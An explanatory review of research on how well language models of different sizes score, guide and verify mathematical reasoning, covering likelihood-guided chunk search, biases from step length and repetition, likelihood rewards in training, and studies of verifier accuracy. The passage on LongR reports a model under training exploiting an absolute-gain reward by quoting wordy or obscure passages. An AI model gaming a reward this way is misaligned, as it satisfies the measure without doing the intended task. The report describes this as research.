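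All the process reward models in the study had 7 billion parameters, so the study offers no direct evidence on whether larger ones are better calibrated. Any improvement may be limited because the correct score depends on which generator is completing the solution. Suppose that, from the same unfinished solution, one generator succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, and that the training data contain equal numbers of continuations from each. The output with the lowest loss is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3 for both generators. A larger verifier may come closer to 0.5, but it can do better only if it can identify the generator from the text.

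## Can a larger model's likelihoods pick good reasoning steps without training?

Training a verifier takes many labelled solutions, and the verifier may not suit a different subject or generator. An ordinary language model can score likelihoods without labels, because it already assigns a probability to every token it reads. If a large model's likelihoods could pick good reasoning steps, anyone could improve a small generator by pairing it with an off-the-shelf larger model. Chegini and Feizi tested three such pairs in 2026. Likelihood scoring beat a majority vote on average in all three, and it also beat a trained process reward model (PRM) in two. It did so only when the large model scored short pieces of text during generation.

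### Scoring twenty tokens at a time

Let $h$ be the problem and the solution so far. The small generator $\pi_s$ writes $k$ possible continuations of exactly $L$ tokens, which the paper calls chunks. The large model $\pi_l$ reads them, and the system computes the average log-probability $\ell$ of each chunk. It then applies one of two scoring rules:

$$S_{\text{likelihood}}(c)=\ell_{\pi_l}(c\mid h), \qquad S_{\text{contrast}}(c)=\ell_{\pi_l}(c\mid h)-\ell_{\pi_s}(c\mid h)$$

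The system adds the highest-scoring chunk to $h$ and repeats until the solution ends. The large model generates none of the text. In the main experiments, each chunk is $L = 20$ tokens long, so a 500-token solution takes 25 choices.

Subtracting the small model's log-probability largely cancels the contribution of tokens to which both models assign similar probabilities. If both give a token a probability of 0.99, it adds nothing to the contrast score. If the large model gives a token 0.6 and the small one gives it 0.2, it adds $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ to the sum before averaging. The contrast score therefore depends mostly on the few tokens where the two probabilities differ substantially.

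The contrast rule also resembles a standard method for imitating one distribution with samples from another. That method would pick a chunk at random, with probability proportional to $\pi_l(c\mid h)/\pi_s(c\mid h)$, and with enough candidates its output would be distributed like the large model's own text. The contrast rule instead takes the chunk with the highest ratio, but it also shifts the output towards the large model's distribution. One would therefore expect the small generator to approach the large model's accuracy and seldom go far beyond it.

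The generators were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, and their scorers were Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, respectively. All six models date from 2024. Chegini and Feizi tested them on 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 500 from MATH, 272 from Minerva Math, 40 from AMC23 and 30 from AIME24. For AMC23 and AIME24, which are small sets of competition problems, they averaged three runs.

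On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator with 32 candidates gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One greedy solution from the generator | 52.8% |
| Whole solutions, highest likelihood under the 32B model | 52.6% |
| Majority vote, no scorer | 63.0% |
| 20-token chunks, likelihood rule | 67.4% |
| 20-token chunks, contrast rule | 68.8% |
| Reasoning steps, 72B process reward model | 69.8% |
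| One greedy solution from the 32B model | 78.0% |

Using the 32-billion-parameter model to choose among 32 finished solutions was no more accurate than taking the generator's single greedy solution. Accuracy fell from 55.8% with eight candidates to 52.6% with 32. Scoring 20-token chunks with the same model and formula gave 67.4%. The one-point difference between the contrast rule and the process reward model (PRM) is well within the sampling error for 500 problems, which is about two points for each figure.

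Chegini and Feizi attribute the poor result for whole solutions to the scorer choosing too late, but that can't be the full explanation. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 83.8% of the problems, so a good scorer could still have chosen a correct solution for most of them. The likelihood of a whole solution must also be a poor guide to which solution is right. Chunks are easier to compare because they have the same length and follow the same text. The improvement from 52.6% to 67.4% therefore reflects both earlier choices and a fairer comparison, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Either explanation would also account for how accuracy changed with chunk length. Accuracy was steady with chunks of 10 or 20 tokens, began to fall at 50 on two of the three benchmarks where the researchers varied the length, and dropped sharply when a chunk covered the whole solution.

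Guided search has one advantage over choosing among finished solutions. The scorer acts while the generator is still writing, so it can steer the generator to correct solutions that it may not produce unaided in the same number of attempts. With the Llama pair and eight candidates on GSM8K, the contrast rule solved 71.3% of the problems. Eight independent solutions included a correct one for only 70.5%, which is the most that any method of choosing among them could have solved.

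### Three pairs of models

Averaging across the five benchmarks lets us compare all three pairs with 16 candidates. The averages weight each benchmark equally, so the two small sets add a lot of noise.

| Average accuracy | Qwen 1.5B with 32B | Llama 1B with 70B | Qwen 7B with 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 31.0% | 15.4% | 52.9% |
| Majority vote | 40.3% | 22.3% | 60.1% |
| Whole solutions, likelihood | 36.3% | 23.0% | 55.7% |
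| Chunks, likelihood rule | 46.4% | 32.0% | 62.3% |
| Chunks, contrast rule | 48.6% | 34.8% | 63.7% |
| 72B process reward model | 46.0% | 29.6% | 65.2% |
| Large model alone | 58.4% | 54.8% | 64.1% |

The contrast rule beats a majority vote by 8.3 points with the first pair and 12.5 with the second, but by only 3.6 with the third, where it also scores 1.5 points below the PRM. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter generator reached 91.7% with the contrast rule and 91.9% with a simple vote.

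Chegini and Feizi suggest that the third pair gained less because its two models are closer in ability. On its own, the 72-billion-parameter model is 11.2 points better than the 7-billion-parameter one, whereas the gap in the first pair is 27.4 points. The Llama pair, which they leave out of this comparison, supports this explanation, with the widest gap (39.4 points) and the largest gain. But the pairs also differ in other ways. The 7-billion-parameter generator makes fewer mistakes, which leaves any scorer less to correct. The PRM is a Qwen model, so it may suit Qwen's solutions better than Llama's.

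The results fit the expectation that the contrast rule mainly makes the small model write more like the large one. With the third pair, the guided small model nearly matches the large model's average and exceeds it by about a point on three of the five benchmarks. Solution lengths also fit this expectation. On MATH, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 652 tokens alone and 492 with the contrast rule and eight candidates, while the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 385. PRM guidance gave longer solutions than the contrast rule, with 589 tokens on MATH and 311 against 173 on GSM8K. A PRM that judges only whether steps are correct would not penalise a restatement, while a likelihood scorer favours steps the large model would be likely to take.

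If the aim is to imitate the large model, it could instead solve the problem itself. With eight candidates on MATH, the 32-billion-parameter scorer processes about 3,900 tokens per problem (8 × 492), and this method reaches 63.2% accuracy. When the same model writes its own solution, it generates 385 tokens and reaches 78.0%. Scoring therefore takes about ten times as much computation by the large model and gives a worse result. It may still be faster, because the large model processes each set of chunks in parallel and runs about 25 sequential steps instead of 385.

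### The effect of scorer size on the same solutions

These results don't show how much the scorer's size matters, because each generator in the main comparison has only one likelihood scorer. The gain over a majority vote includes the benefit of choosing every 20 tokens, which a smaller scorer might also provide. The small model's greedy solution, which takes that model's most probable token at each step, reached 52.8% on MATH, compared with 67.4% when chunks were chosen by the 32-billion-parameter model's likelihoods. Based on this rough comparison, the larger model probably contributes a good part of the gain. A direct test of the effect of size would keep the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and the 20-token chunks and replace the scorer with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

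The cleanest size comparison in the paper uses a different score, self-certainty, which measures how sharply a model's predictions concentrate on a few tokens. For a solution of $n$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the model's prediction for token $i$, and let $u$ be a distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Then

$$\text{self-certainty}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p_i)$$

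where the KL term is the average of $\log(u/p_i)$ over the vocabulary.

The score is zero if the model considers every token equally probable at every position, and it rises as the predictions become more uneven. Chegini and Feizi computed it with both the small and the large model of each pair, for the same finished solutions, and selected the solution with the highest value. Only the scorer changed. These are the results with 32 candidates:

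| Accuracy | Qwen: scored by 1.5B | Qwen: scored by 32B | Qwen: majority vote | Llama: scored by 1B | Llama: scored by 70B | Llama: majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% | 46.6% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| MATH | 52.6% | 53.6% | 63.0% | 25.8% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| Minerva Math | 20.6% | 26.5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| AMC23 | 30.8% | 35.8% | 34.2% | 18.3% | 19.2% | 16.7% |
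| AIME24 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The larger scorer does better in every row, but the gain varies widely. It is 16.1 points for the Llama pair on GSM8K and one point for the Qwen pair on MATH. With 8 or 16 candidates, the larger Qwen scorer was slightly worse than the smaller one on MATH. Both Qwen scorers also did worse than a majority vote on MATH, by about ten points with 32 candidates. The larger Llama scorer was 2.6 points behind the vote on MATH with 32 candidates, but 1.6 points ahead with 8.

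Scorer size also matters less when the score only adjusts a vote. In one variant, each solution votes for its final answer with a weight that depends on its self-certainty rank. On GSM8K with the Llama pair, replacing the small scorer with the large one raised accuracy by 1.9 points, from 57.2% to 59.1%, compared with 16.1 points for direct selection. The weighted vote depends mostly on how often each answer occurs, which is the same for both scorers.

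However, self-certainty and likelihood are related but different measures. Self-certainty is how confident the scorer is about what comes next, while likelihood is the probability it assigns to the text that actually follows.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model's likelihoods can predict if a first model's answer is right. Their score was $\exp(-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the average log-probability the second model assigns to the answer. Two of their scoring models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, are similar in size, but the first solves 90% of GSM8K math problems and the second 61%. On the same answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, their AUROCs were 0.652 and 0.653, so the stronger model's likelihoods separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the weaker model's.

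On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, strength seemed to matter much more. Without supporting text, Llama-3-8B answered 67% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 59%. When they scored the small Llama model's answers, their AUROCs were 0.938 and 0.738 respectively. But Llama-3-8B belongs to the same family as the generator in both tests, and models tend to give familiar wording a higher probability. This may have exaggerated the difference on TriviaQA and hidden Qwen's advantage on GSM8K.

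Gorbett and Jana correlated the scorer's AUROC with its lead in accuracy over the generator across all their pairs. The correlation was 0.63 on TriviaQA, but the correlations on MMLU (0.12) and GSM8K (−0.22) were not statistically significant. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, some of the best scorers were about the generator's size but from another family. For example, Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.896 on answers by OLMo-3-7B. Such scorers may do well because they make different mistakes from the generator. Chegini and Feizi only paired models from the same family, so they could not have found this effect.

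A further comparison by Gorbett and Jana suggests why a stronger scorer can fail to improve a likelihood score. On GSM8K, checking whether the second model's own answer agreed with the first model's gave an average AUROC of 0.898, while the likelihood the second model assigned to the first model's solution gave only 0.623. On MMLU the two methods were almost equal, at 0.756 and 0.749. A multiple-choice answer is very short, so its likelihood depends almost entirely on which answer the scorer would give. A worked solution contains many other tokens, and the scorer's knowledge of the right answer affects few of them. Asking the second model directly for P(True) was no better than using its likelihood on any of the tests, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60.

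These scorers had at most 8 billion parameters, and with only one answer per question, the AUROCs do not measure ranking within a problem.

*STEP* shows that the reliability of a likelihood score depends heavily on which tokens it includes. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters wrote out their reasoning on four multiple-choice tests. The average likelihood of all the text separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58. The probability that the same model gave to its final answer after each step, with more weight on later steps, had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.92. Because the scorer and the text were the same in both cases, the gain came entirely from scoring the answer instead of the reasoning. Scoring the answer works only when the possible answers are known or the model has already reached one.

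### Why longer steps score higher

Chegini and Feizi used chunks of fixed length because likelihood scores favour long steps. They split the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions into ordinary reasoning steps and scored the first two steps with the 32-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, MATH and Minerva Math, longer steps had higher average probabilities, even though the average divides by length.

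Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, trace this bias to the first token of a step. A step can begin in many ways, such as "So", "But" or "Wait", so whichever word comes first tends to have a low probability. Suppose the first token has log-probability $-f$ and each of the others has $-r$. The average for a step of $n$ tokens is then

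$$\ell=-\frac{f+(n-1)r}{n}=-r-\frac{f-r}{n}$$

The second term is a penalty for starting a step that shrinks as the step gets longer. With $f=6$ and $r=0.4$, a step of 8 tokens scores −1.10 and a step of 67 tokens scores −0.48, although both are equally predictable after the first word.

One of their real examples is the 8-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." Its first token had a log-probability of −6.69, and the step averaged −2.15. A 67-token step that also began with "But again" averaged −0.41. Leaving out the first token changes the averages to −1.51 and −0.33, which removes about a third of the difference. The second token was also improbable in both steps, so the first token explains only part of the problem. The longer step's content may also have been more predictable.

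That study used Qwen3-4B, a base model from 2025, to choose training solutions written by four larger models. The bias had a large effect. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the solutions with the highest plain likelihood scored 59.4% on MATH-500. When Wang and colleagues ignored the first token of every step while choosing the solutions, the trained model scored 77.8%. The best correction also varied with which model wrote the solutions, and was almost twice as strong for those by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as for all the solutions together.

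A larger scorer is unlikely to remove this bias. Several openings are reasonable at the start of a step, so even a perfect predictor would divide its probability among them, and $f$ would remain high. A larger model mostly predicts the remaining tokens better, which lowers $r$. In the formula, with $f$ at 6, lowering $r$ from 0.5 to 0.3 slightly increases the advantage of the 67-token step over the 8-token one, from 0.61 to 0.63. The bias appeared in measurements with scorers of both 4 and 32 billion parameters, but the two studies scored different texts, so they do not show whether it becomes weaker or stronger with size.

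*From Tokens to Steps* scores a step by the log-probability of its least likely token, which avoids the dilution but creates the opposite bias. A longer step has more chances to contain an improbable token, so its minimum tends to be lower. The minimum may also often fall on the first word and reveal little about the reasoning after it. The paper also uses the model's attention weights to measure how strongly a step draws on the problem and earlier steps. Adding this measure to likelihood raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.2% to 85.4%.

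Using chunks of equal length removes most of the bias, but one 20-token chunk can still contain the starts of two steps while another contains none. The contrast rule should reduce the remaining bias, because the small model also assigns low probability to the first word of a step.

### Why repeated text scores higher

Text also becomes more probable when it repeats what came before. In an example from *The Signal is in the Steps*, the number 177 appears three times in a solution. A model gave its last digit a probability of 16.0% in the first calculation, 90.4% in the check, and 99.99% in the final answer. The later probabilities mostly reflect copying. Averaging over the whole solution therefore gives it a higher score for repeating the number, and repetition also raised the score of the wrong answer "3" in the paper's other example.

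The researchers measured the effect by scoring about 800 solutions from each of three reasoning models twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. Tokens were more probable with the full text throughout a solution, and the difference grew towards the end, where there is more earlier text to repeat. The effect was strongest for Qwen3-32B, whose solutions were wordy and repetitive.

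A larger model should not help here either. Solutions do repeat their results, so a model that gives repetition a high probability is predicting correctly, and a better predictor will give it at least as high a probability. *The Signal is in the Steps* tests scorers of two sizes, but for choosing training data. For each problem, a Qwen2.5 model picked one of several correct solutions, and it was then trained on its choices.

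| Average accuracy after training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions chosen at random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Highest likelihood, full preceding text | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Highest likelihood, nearby steps only | 44.0% | 72.6% |

When each step's score depended on all the preceding text, the 7-billion-parameter model chose about as well as chance and the 32-billion-parameter model chose slightly worse. Both chose clearly better when the score depended only on the problem and the few steps before it. All the candidates had correct final answers, so the test measures which solutions are useful for training and does not show how well either model would detect mistakes.

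Restricting the context makes some errors harder to detect in guided search. If an early step is wrong, later steps that follow correctly from it can still score well, and a scorer without that early step in its context cannot detect later steps that contradict it.

In the search by Chegini and Feizi, all candidates follow the same text, so long solutions have no general advantage over short ones. But a chunk that restates an earlier result can still score higher than one that takes a new step. The contrast rule should help considerably with this. If the large model gives a repeated token a probability of 0.9999 and the small model gives it 0.99, the token adds only 0.01 to the sum, compared with 1.10 in the earlier example, where the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2. This may be one reason why the contrast rule beat plain likelihood by an average of 2.8 points with the first Qwen pair and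 2.2 with the Llama pair. Chegini and Feizi explain the gain more generally, saying that subtracting the small model's score picks out the places where the large model contributes something beyond the small one.

The subtraction cannot correct a mistake that is also likely under the large model. If the large model assigns a higher probability than the small one to a common error, such as the wrong step in the coat example, both rules will favour that error.

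### A likelihood score as a training reward

Ping, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, varied the scorer's size over three values, but they used the score to train a model instead of choosing its output. Their aim was to improve reasoning about long documents. The model being trained reads a document and a question, quotes passages while it reasons, and gives an answer. A second model, whose parameters stay fixed, scores each quoted passage $s$ with and without the document $c$:

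$$r(s,c)=1-\frac{\ell(s\mid c)}{\ell(s)}$$

If the average log-probability of a passage is −4 without the document and −0.4 with it, the reward is 0.9. A sentence that is easy to guess without the document earns less, because the document adds little to its probability. This reward measures only the likelihood of the quotations, and a separate reward depends on whether the answer matches the known correct one.

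Ping and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters using scorers of three sizes. They tested the trained models on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| LongBench v2 score | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.64 | 25.65 |
| Trained with a 1.7B scorer | 34.59 | 35.09 |
| Trained with a 4B scorer | 36.23 | 35.44 |
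| Trained with a 32B scorer | 36.83 | 36.08 |

Both models' scores increase with the scorer's size, but only slightly. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter scorer with one eight times larger adds 0.60 and 0.64 points. When Ping and colleagues tested the same trained 8-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, its score varied from 35.79 to 37.77, a range more than three times as large as either gain. The evidence for the likelihood reward itself is stronger, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.81 with the same prompts but no reward for quotations, which is below the lowest of the three seeds' scores.

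The 4-billion-parameter scorer in *LongR* has an easier job than guiding a search, so its results don't show that a model of that size is large enough to guide one. It only has to detect that a passage becomes predictable once the document is available, which is the same copying effect that distorts the scores of reasoning steps. Even a small model can copy well, but judging a new step in a proof requires knowledge that it may not have.

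Random scoring errors also do less harm when the score is used as a training reward than when it is used for selection. During training, the model writes 16 responses to each question, and many rewards each change its parameters slightly, so errors in both directions tend to cancel out. Once training is over, the model answers without the scorer, whereas in guided search a single bad score can ruin the solution.

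But training gives the model time to learn how to exploit consistent errors. Ping and colleagues tried a reward based on the absolute gain in log-probability instead of the relative gain. It encouraged the model to quote needlessly wordy or obscure passages, which are improbable without the document and therefore leave room for a large gain. They fixed this by changing the formula while keeping the same 4-billion-parameter scorer.

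## When does a stronger verifier stop helping?

Generative verifiers can use their own problem-solving ability when they check a solution, so stronger ones should judge better. *Variation in Verification*, a 2025 study from Salesforce AI Research, tested this using 15 models as both generators and verifiers. A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty and with generators that were not too strong. In other cases it added little, mainly because no verifier in the study helped much.

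### Fifteen models checking each other's work

Fourteen of the models were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most date from 2024, and the newest, Qwen3, from 2025. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in three domains: 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language.

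Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. If $p_G(x)$ is the share of generator $G$'s solutions to problem $x$ that are right, the difficulty score is the average over a set of generators $\mathcal{G}$:

$$d(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}}p_G(x)$$

A high score means the problem is easy. Each verifier judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, four correct and four incorrect when the generator had produced enough of both.

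To measure the benefit of verification, the researchers compared the solutions that a verifier accepts with all 64. Let $c_i$ be 1 if solution $i$ is correct and $V_i$ be 1 if the verifier accepts it. The verification gain on a problem is

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i c_iV_i}{\sum_i V_i}-p_G(x)$$

and it is zero if the verifier rejects everything. This is the gain from picking an accepted solution at random, so it corresponds to the ceiling $tp/s$ in the earlier success formula, minus $p$.

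### Why verifiers reject correct answers to hard problems

Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, in all three domains and across model families. The share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The written checks suggest why a stronger verifier can stop helping. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer is more likely to be wrong on hard problems. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question asks for the probability that the bags end up the same. Bob has six balls to choose from and two of them have the right colour, so the answer is 1/3. A 3-billion-parameter model got this right. GPT-4o agreed that two of the six choices worked, but said the answer should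 be 1/5 and rejected the solution.

To find out how common this is, the researchers sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's checks of correct solutions at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini look for mistakes in them. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. That is a large share, but such mistakes don't explain most of the wrongful rejections, and a mistake in the check may not have caused the rejection.

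A simplified verifier shows what follows if comparing answers is all it does. It solves the problem correctly with probability $v$ and accepts a solution only if the two answers match. When verifier and generator are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability $m$. The true and false positive rates are then

$$t=v,\qquad f=(1-v)\,m$$

Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, is

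$$\frac{t+(1-f)}{2}=\frac{1-m}{2}+\frac{1+m}{2}\,v$$

This explains why verifiers in the study did worse than a coin toss on hard language-reasoning questions, some of which offer only three options. A verifier that always picks a wrong option never accepts a correct solution. With three options, it also accepts half of the wrong solutions, assuming they are evenly spread between the two wrong options, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options it would be 44%, and with open-ended mathematical answers, which seldom match by chance, it would be close to 50%.

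### Strong generators make errors that are harder to catch

The generator's strength had little effect on how often verifiers accepted correct solutions, but a much larger effect on how often they caught errors. Acceptance of correct solutions was mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its ratio $t/f$ would fall from 3.1 to 1.2, a level at which filtering barely improves the odds of a correct answer.

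The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution per problem from each generator, so the trend does not arise because strong generators fail only on the hardest problems. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key could still contribute, since a strong model is more likely to be right where the key is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are also an extreme case because they come from the same model family, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

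The researchers then asked GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, slips in basic arithmetic or elementary facts, and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these surface errors. Their other errors are deeper, either a missed case or a wrong assumption from which the rest of the solution follows correctly.

Two solutions to the same problem illustrate this. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added the odd case to the even ones and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and found the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, the only even prime, and arrived at 25/36 without contradicting itself. Qwen2.5-72B repeated this argument and accepted it, although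 it had the ability to solve the problem, as its check of the Llama-3.1-8B solution showed.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Justified or Just Convincing?* when they studied how explanations affect the reader. They had three small commercial models judge answers with and without their explanations, and measured how well the explanations helped the judges tell right answers from wrong ones. On all five benchmarks, the most accurate generators, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, tended to rank among the lowest on this measure. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often ranked higher, and the difference came mainly from the wrong answers.

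Explanations also helped raters catch fewer errors after the model was trained on people's preferences. Zhu and colleagues looked at an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to school mathematics problems that raters had failed to catch without an explanation. With the explanation, raters caught 71.7% of them when the model had only learned to imitate good responses, and 60.2% after the preference training. That training may make every explanation more fluent, including those that lead to wrong answers.

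### Does a better solver make a better checker?

In *Variation in Verification*, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relation was nearly linear when averaged over all problems. It was less regular when the problems were split by difficulty.

On problems of medium difficulty, where the average generator solves 40% to 50% of attempts, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, with a correlation above 0.9, but verification improved much less than solving. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and verified solutions with a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while another model solved about 50% and verified with about 70%. The simplified verifier above would have gained at least 15 points over that range. Real verifiers must therefore depend less on their own solutions than it does, which fits the finding that most wrongful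 rejections contained no detected solving mistake.

On hard problems, verification accuracy no longer rose with the verifier's solving ability. Where the average generator solved 20% to 30% of problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy near 70%. In the other two domains, accuracy on hard problems also stayed flat as solving ability increased. The paper proposes that a verifier must pass some threshold of solving ability before its checks become reliable, and that none of these models passed it. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if verifiers that solve more problems share more of the generators' wrong answers.

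Easy problems show the opposite mismatch. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies as verifiers were about ten points apart. Once a model can solve every problem, its reliability as a verifier depends on whether it notices subtle mistakes in someone else's argument, which its solving score doesn't measure. A model's price also doesn't show whether it can solve a particular task. In a very small test, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that an expensive judge praised a bug of a kind that appeared in its own answers, while a cheaper judge that could solve the task did not.

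### Where GPT-4o adds little over a 7-billion-parameter model

*Variation in Verification* compared the gains from using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to verify the same solutions. The gains were similar on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and whenever the generator was strong. The choice of verifier matters little in these cases because neither helps much, not because the small one is good enough. Either verifier added about ten points at most, and often less.

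As the success formula showed, filtering gains little when the generator is nearly always right. It also gains little when the generator is nearly always wrong, unless the verifier accepts very few wrong solutions. Suppose that 1% of solutions are correct and the verifier accepts every correct one. If it also accepts half of the wrong ones, 2% of the accepted solutions are correct. Halving the false positive rate to 25% raises this to only 4%, and a rate of 5%, which would be excellent by the standards of this study, raises it to only 17%.

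Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same sensitivity when dividing a fixed number of attempts among many problems. A policy that used the verifier's verdicts and past success rates to choose which problem to try next raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain persisted when the verifier wrongly rejected 20% of correct solutions, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. Most of the trained reward models Bae tested on hard problems barely distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones.

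With strong generators, both verifiers missed most errors. GPT-4o was the "strong" verifier, but it was not much better than the strongest generators. On one set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, it solved 95.2% itself and Qwen3-4B solved 93.8%. So the study shows what happens when generators are nearly as capable as their verifier, but it provides less evidence about a verifier that is much more capable than a strong generator.

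Verification helped most with generators of weak to moderate strength, whose errors were still easy to catch and which produced enough correct solutions to choose from. On the same 181 problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without a verifier and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. Over all the problems in each domain, filtering closed less of the gap, mostly between 30% and 50%.

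### Do the patterns hold for newer and larger models?

The researchers repeated parts of the study with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their reasoning mode, which writes a long chain of thought before the verdict. These verifiers also accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and caught fewer errors by stronger generators, although this drop looked milder. Unlike the other verifiers, they caught more errors on easier problems. Qwen3-235B, tested without the reasoning mode and only on mathematics, showed both main patterns. So did Qwen2.5-72B when the prompt told it to solve the problem first or to check each step in turn, so the original prompt probably did not cause these patterns.

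Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error, relied on an earlier error or lacked sufficient support. The table gives balanced accuracy for verifiers of different sizes, where guessing would score 50%.

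| Verifier series | Sizes | Single steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B / 14B / 72B | 48.8 / 60.5 / 56.0 | 55.7 / 63.4 / 61.1 |
| Qwen3 | 8B / 14B / 32B / 235B | 65.3 / 65.5 / 64.0 / 72.6 | 77.6 / 74.6 / 67.9 / 79.4 |
| gpt-oss | 20B / 120B | 75.2 / 78.1 | 83.9 / 83.9 |
| GPT-5 | mini / full | 81.1 / 86.5 | 81.9 / 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 process reward model | 7B / 72B | 57.6 / 55.8 | 63.1 / 66.8 |

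A verifier's size is a poor guide to how well it checks reasoning. Qwen3 did not improve between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and a process reward model ten times larger was slightly worse at judging single steps. Training mattered more than size. The smallest Qwen3 model beat the largest Qwen2.5 model by nine points on steps, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss beat every Qwen model. The weaker verifiers failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. Larger models did sometimes do better on a harder task. When Pandit and colleagues asked for the first wrong step, the larger gpt-oss model scored 64.0% and the smaller one 46.1%, although the two scored about the same on whole solutions.

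Frontier models from early 2026 were still better at verifying proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters on model-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups came from flawed proofs, which the open models accepted 13.3 percentage points more often on average. The rates at which the two groups rejected sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

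Naik and colleagues read the checks in which verifiers had missed an error and found two common failures, both of which occurred in all the models. Sometimes the verifier repeated the flawed argument and approved it, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the primes. At other times it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and accepted the proof as if that argument had been there. Filling a gap takes some skill, so being better at mathematics doesn't guarantee that a verifier will avoid the second failure.

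*Trust but Verify* (2026) also provides a comparison of early 2026 models in which only the verifier changes. One model defends its answers against challenges from another, and the outcome decides which answers to trust. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered graduate-level science questions, the trusted answers were 6.6 points more accurate than the rest with the small Gemini Flash-Lite as challenger, and 17.3 points more accurate with GPT-5.5-pro. GPT-5.5-pro challenged answers for 14.3 rounds on average and Flash-Lite for 1.9, so the larger gap reflects more checking as well as a stronger model.

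A verifier that is too weak for the subject can even make the selection worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to a set of very hard expert questions, the trusted answers were 7.1 points less accurate than the others. The paper attributes this to Haiku being able to object only to questions it partly understood, while letting through those it could not assess. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro challenging, the trusted answers were 27.9 points more accurate than the others. However, both the answering model and the challenger differed between these two pairs.

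### Is an outsider better than a larger relative?

Unlike Flash-Lite, GPT-5.5-pro came from a different company than the model it was checking. If models in the same family share training data and methods, they may also share mistakes, so a larger model from that family could miss errors that a model from another company would catch.

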